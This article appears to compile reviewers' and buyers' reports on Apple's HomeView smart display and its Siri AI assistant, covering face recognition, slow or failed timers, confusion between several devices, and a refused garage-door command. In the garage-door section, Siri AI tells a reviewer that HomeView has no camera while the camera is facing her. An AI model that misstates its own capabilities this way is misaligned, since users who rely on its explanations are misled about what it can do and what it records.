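In reviewers' homes, HomeView was better at recognizing people than at answering their requests. Most testers who described its recognition in November 2026 were satisfied with it, while opinions of Siri AI ranged from "genuinely useful" to not worth leaving switched on. Reviewers and buyers reported few results for requests like finding a recipe in old messages, and said much more about timers, music and a garage door.

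### The tests

The main reviews came out on 12 November, the day before HomeView went on sale, and most reviewers had used it for about a week. Horaczek (2026) kept a tabletop model on his kitchen counter for that long and, in *Apple HomeView smart home hub review*, considered it an easy addition for people already committed to Apple equipment.

Five other tests are easier to compare. Jacob Krol wrote TechRadar's *I lived with two Apple HomeViews for 8 days*, and Mike Prospero wrote Tom's Guide's *Apple HomeView review*. Jason Snell, who has used smart displays in his kitchen for years, published *HomeView review* (Snell, 2026) on his site Six Colors. John Gruber described his family's week with the device in *Jason Snell’s HomeView Review* (Gruber, 2026).

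The fullest written account of technology journalist Joanna Stern's video is Slashdot's *Siri Glitches Ruin Reviewer's Test of Apple's New 'HomeView' Smart Speaker* (2026). It credits the video to an unnamed Wall Street Journal reviewer, but *HomeView Reviews* (Tsai, 2026) links to the same video under Stern's name.

| Tester | Length | Devices and people | What worked | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
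| Krol, TechRadar | Eight days | Two displays | Personalization, and Siri AI on the whole | Some requests were slow |
| Prospero, Tom's Guide | One week | HomeView alongside an Amazon display | Personalized home screens | Siri was weaker than Amazon's Alexa+ |
| Stern, as described by Slashdot | One week | Stern's household, including a young son | Face recognition and most home controls | Siri AI was slow, misheard requests or refused them |
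| Snell | One week | One tabletop display in a kitchen | Siri AI, some of the time | Other requests got no answer or a wrong one |
| Gruber | Just over a week | One display, with Gruber, his wife and his son enrolled | Setting up all three people | The family was unsure what to do with it |

### Recognizing people

Stern concluded that face recognition worked well. Wilmot (2026), in *Apple HomeView review* for T3, thought it was particularly useful for busy homes. Her reasons to buy included HomeView's ability to recognize up to six household members and keep their information separate. Six is the maximum Apple advertises, so she may not have tested the display with that many people. Even Prospero, whose review was among the harshest, listed the personalized home screens first among the good points.

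For one of her three challenges, Stern disguised herself as the father in Apple's HomeView commercial. The actor presumably had no profile on her display, so the disguise could show at most whether HomeView still recognized Stern. To test security against impersonation, one enrolled resident would have to try to pass for another.

Jennifer Pattison Tuohy reported the most serious privacy problem in her review for The Verge. She found authentication clunky at times, and private information such as text messages sometimes stayed available to another person after the user had walked away (Voorhees, 2026, *Apple HomeView Review Roundup*).

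HomeView had shown the messages to the right person and then failed to hide them, so better face matching would not have prevented the problem. Apple could make the display return to the household screen sooner, but people would then have to authenticate more often, which would make HomeView even clunkier.

Apple warns on its support pages that the display may not recognize someone wearing sunglasses, according to Gizchina's *Apple HomeView Has a Great Screen and Weak Siri* (2026). Prospero objected that HomeView has no physical button for turning off its camera or microphone, a feature Amazon's displays have.

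### The case for HomeView

The favourable reviewers liked that the display fitted into their routines without distracting them. Krol found the personalization thoughtful and Siri much smarter than before. He thought HomeView's best quality was that it was "useful when I need it" and otherwise stayed in the background, which is close to what Apple's executives had said they wanted.

Voorhees reports that Chance Miller of 9to5Mac came to rely daily on the HomeView in his kitchen for timers, recipes, music, photos and Siri requests. Snell had been dissatisfied with Amazon's and Google's displays for years. He had returned his Echo Show long ago, put the Google display on the recycling pile, and decided to keep HomeView despite its faults.

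Tuohy called HomeView powerful enough to run her smart home but "simple enough for anyone in it to use", which most directly supports the idea of a shared device. Often only one enthusiast in a home understands its technology, and everyone else has to ask that person for help. A display that the whole family can use would be an improvement even if Siri AI failed to find recipes.

Billy Steele of Engadget gave HomeView 8.4 out of 10, Krol four stars out of five, Tuohy 7 out of 10 and Prospero two and a half stars out of five. The scores are a poor guide to the quality of its personal answers, because reviewers were also judging the hardware, the sound and the choice of apps. Prospero scored it low partly because he was disappointed that it was not a small television.

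### Personal answers

The reviews support Apple's basic claim that HomeView can reach information on a person's phone. Qureshi (2026) writes in *HomeView Reviews Are In, and Apple Promises a December Siri Fix*, a summary of The Verge's review, that Siri AI opens a recognized user's messages, reminders and calendar when that person has a compatible iPhone nearby. Stern also said in her video that the device could confirm who she was and "pull up all sorts of information from my phone".

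Neither account describes anyone asking HomeView to find a particular fact in a conversation. Opening Messages is much easier than finding one recipe in years of conversations. Miller used HomeView for recipes, but those may have come from an app or the web rather than a conversation.

Steele (2026), in *Apple HomeView review*, had reservations about how much the display depends on an iPhone or iPad. Gizchina reports that he found Siri became worse when the iPhone was out of range and fell back on general answers. This happens because Apple chose to leave the index of personal content on the phone. Someone who asks when a friend is landing could still be confused to get general advice on checking flights, unless Siri AI explains that it can't reach the phone.

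In a separate test, Tom's Guide compared Siri with Alexa+ and Google's Gemini. According to Gizchina, Siri gave shorter answers and could not finish some tasks. Asked about an Audrey Hepburn film set in Rome, it returned a list of Christmas movies. The film was presumably *Roman Holiday*, so Siri may have found the right title and then searched for holiday movies. A search through someone's messages could similarly return something that is related to the request but doesn't answer it.

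### Simple requests that failed

Many of the failures involved requests that need no personal data. When Stern's young son asked what 10 times 40 was, the answer took three minutes. Siri sometimes misheard Stern or got stuck "thinking and thinking and thinking". She called it "about as reliable as a Magic 8 Ball", a toy that answers questions at random. She did find Siri AI useful for some things on her iPhone.

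Tsai quotes Snell as saying that Siri AI sometimes seems to "go off in its own world" and sometimes works just as advertised. Kirk McElhearn turned Siri AI off because half the time it did nothing when he asked for timers, alarms or additions to his grocery list. His post appears among reactions to HomeView, but he doesn't say in the passage which device he was using.

Within days, several buyers on the MacRumors forum reported that HomeView would not set timers or alarms and prompted them to update its software, even though it showed the software as up to date. One said that a senior adviser at AppleCare, Apple's support service, knew of other cases and that fully restarting the paired iPhone had fixed the problem. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Apple's buggy HomeView launch is making Google Home look good* that others had to restart both the phone and the display.

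If restarting a phone fixes a kitchen timer, HomeView probably relies on the phone for more than personal answers. A fault in one person's iPhone could then interrupt functions that Apple presents as shared.

A fault that blocks every timer until someone restarts a phone also helps explain why reviewers disagreed, because it can cause problems all week in one household and never appear in another. If Siri AI failed at random, everyone who used it for a week should see roughly the same number of failures. The Verge had testers with both experiences. Tuohy gave HomeView a fairly good score, but her colleague Tom Warren wanted to return his after a few days. He blamed most of its bugs on Siri AI and was surprised that Apple had released it in that state.

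Some buyers returned their devices. Keverenge quotes one who could never complete the setup, even after removing a VPN, trying another Wi-Fi access point and calling Apple Support. Another liked the industrial design but returned the device because they found the software too frustrating.

HomeView also compared poorly with Apple's older speakers at basic tasks. Mario Guzmán found Siri AI noticeably slower than the previous Siri on a HomePod at setting cooking timers, one of the most common uses of a kitchen speaker, though the older Siri could do much less overall. Dan Moren, who writes for Six Colors with Snell, wanted HomeView to match his HomePod mini at basic tasks "before I trust it with anything else".

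Google had the same trouble when it replaced Google Assistant with Gemini. Keverenge recalls that some users regretted the upgrade and even wanted refunds, and that Google has since made timers and complex home commands more reliable. That improvement is mildly encouraging for HomeView's owners. Google's experience also suggests that replacing a simple voice assistant with a language model tends to make simple commands less reliable at first.

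### One person and several devices

Apple had shown several people making requests of one display, but reviewers more often described one person talking to several devices. The app developer Christian Selig found that HomeView took over every "Hey Siri" command from the other devices in the house but didn't respond. It began responding a few hours later without any repair. Guzmán's requests went to HomeView even when he stood next to his HomePod.

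Some owners asked HomeView for music, and their iPhones carried out the command instead. In Stern's home, the devices answered each other. Her iPhone said that Siri was built in, HomeView said that it was downloading support for Siri, and the iPhone then gave instructions for installing the Apple Support app.

Favourable reviewers recommend HomeView mainly to people who already own Apple devices, but those people are also the most likely to have several devices in the kitchen that can hear a request. Choosing the right device is part of answering a personal request, because a HomePod without a screen can't show a recipe even if Siri AI has found it.

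### The garage door and Apple's response

Apple partly intended the best-known failure Stern encountered. When she asked HomeView to open her garage door, Siri AI said it couldn't help with that on this device and told her to use the Home app, which HomeView has. Rewording the request produced the same answer.

Apple told Stern that HomeView would open doors and garages only when someone tapped the screen, in case a stranger shouted a command from outside. She found this hard to accept from a device that recognized her face and showed her private information. Apple's caution is defensible, since an open door, unlike a wrongly displayed text, can let in a burglar. But a visitor in the kitchen could presumably tap the screen, so the rule protected the home only from people within earshot of the device who couldn't reach its screen.

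When Stern pressed Siri AI for an explanation, it correctly said that anyone nearby can speak to a shared speaker. It then told her that HomeView had no camera, while the camera was pointing at her. The refusal followed Apple's rule, but the statement about the camera was a hallucination, a confident false statement by an AI model. Users therefore can't depend on Siri AI's explanation of why a request failed. If it says it can't find a friend's flight, the phone may be out of range, the message may not exist, or the search may have missed it.

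An Apple spokesperson said a software update in December would let HomeView unlock doors and open garages by voice once it had recognized a user, and would correct the false statement about the camera. Qureshi describes the update more broadly, as a fix for Siri AI's problems carrying out requests. Slashdot and Keverenge mention only the doors and the camera, and Keverenge warns that the update may not address every complaint. None of the three mentions a fix for timers, or for messages that stay on the screen after their owner has left.

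The promised change would make recognition errors more serious, because a false match could then unlock the house as well as reveal a text conversation. The risk depends largely on what Apple counts as recognizing a user. A stranger shouting through a window should not be able to unlock the door if the camera must see the person, but a recording might work if a familiar voice is enough.

### The results against Apple's demonstrations

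The table compares these results with the tasks Apple showed in October. A task counts as "not tested" if the accounts above describe no specific attempt at it.

| Task | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding something in messages | Not tested | HomeView opened recognized users' messages, but the accounts describe no search for a particular item |
| Combining it with a map or travel time | Not tested | The accounts describe no request like the one about the friend's flight |
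| Updating a list | Mixed | McElhearn's simple requests, including grocery-list additions, failed about half the time, possibly on another device |
| Switching between people | Mixed | Recognition worked well for Stern, but Tuohy found authentication clunky and messages sometimes stayed visible |
| Handling competing requests | Not tested | The accounts describe several devices responding to one person, but not several people addressing one display |

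The closest evidence on Apple's longer scenes is Gizchina's report that Siri AI failed at multi-step home tasks in Stern's tests. The report doesn't specify the tasks or which steps went wrong. The failures still suggest that Siri AI could struggle with a request involving a recipe, a market and a shopping list, especially since it sometimes failed with just a timer.

### How much a week of testing can reveal

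These results come from about a dozen households, most of which had the display for a week or less. That was enough time to notice that Siri AI is slow, but far too little to find a rare recognition error. Suppose a total of 30 visitors walked past the reviewers' displays, and each had the 0.06% chance of a false match used as an illustration earlier. The chance that at least one reviewer would have seen a false match is about 2%. If 100,000 homes each had 30 different visitors a year, the same rate would produce about 1,800 false matches a year, though the phone conditions would block some of them.

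The reviewers also didn't describe any tests with twins or similar-looking siblings, whom HomeView is most likely to confuse. Gruber enrolled his wife and son, but said he hadn't had much time for the device and had used it more like a casual owner than an expert. His family was unsure what to do with HomeView, which is useful evidence about its appeal but little evidence about its accuracy.

Reviewers' homes differ from most buyers' homes in ways that could help or hurt the results. Technology writers tend to own recent iPhones, which TechRadar says the full experience requires. But Stern's home was unusually complicated because she had connected Ring and Nest equipment to Siri through a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, in her basement. This setup did not affect the garage door, which Apple had deliberately blocked, but a simpler home might have fewer other faults.

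Buyers also reported the fault. The longest MacRumors thread, which had passed 100 posts by 16 November, is good evidence that the fault existed in several homes. It is weak evidence of how common the fault was, because one owner can post many times and people whose timers work have little reason to join in.

All these tests also used HomeView's earliest public software, with an assistant that Apple still called a beta. The December update could make some results out of date, particularly those about doors. To find out whether the update helps with personal requests, a tester would need to ask the same questions before and after installing it, using messages with known contents and several people's phones.
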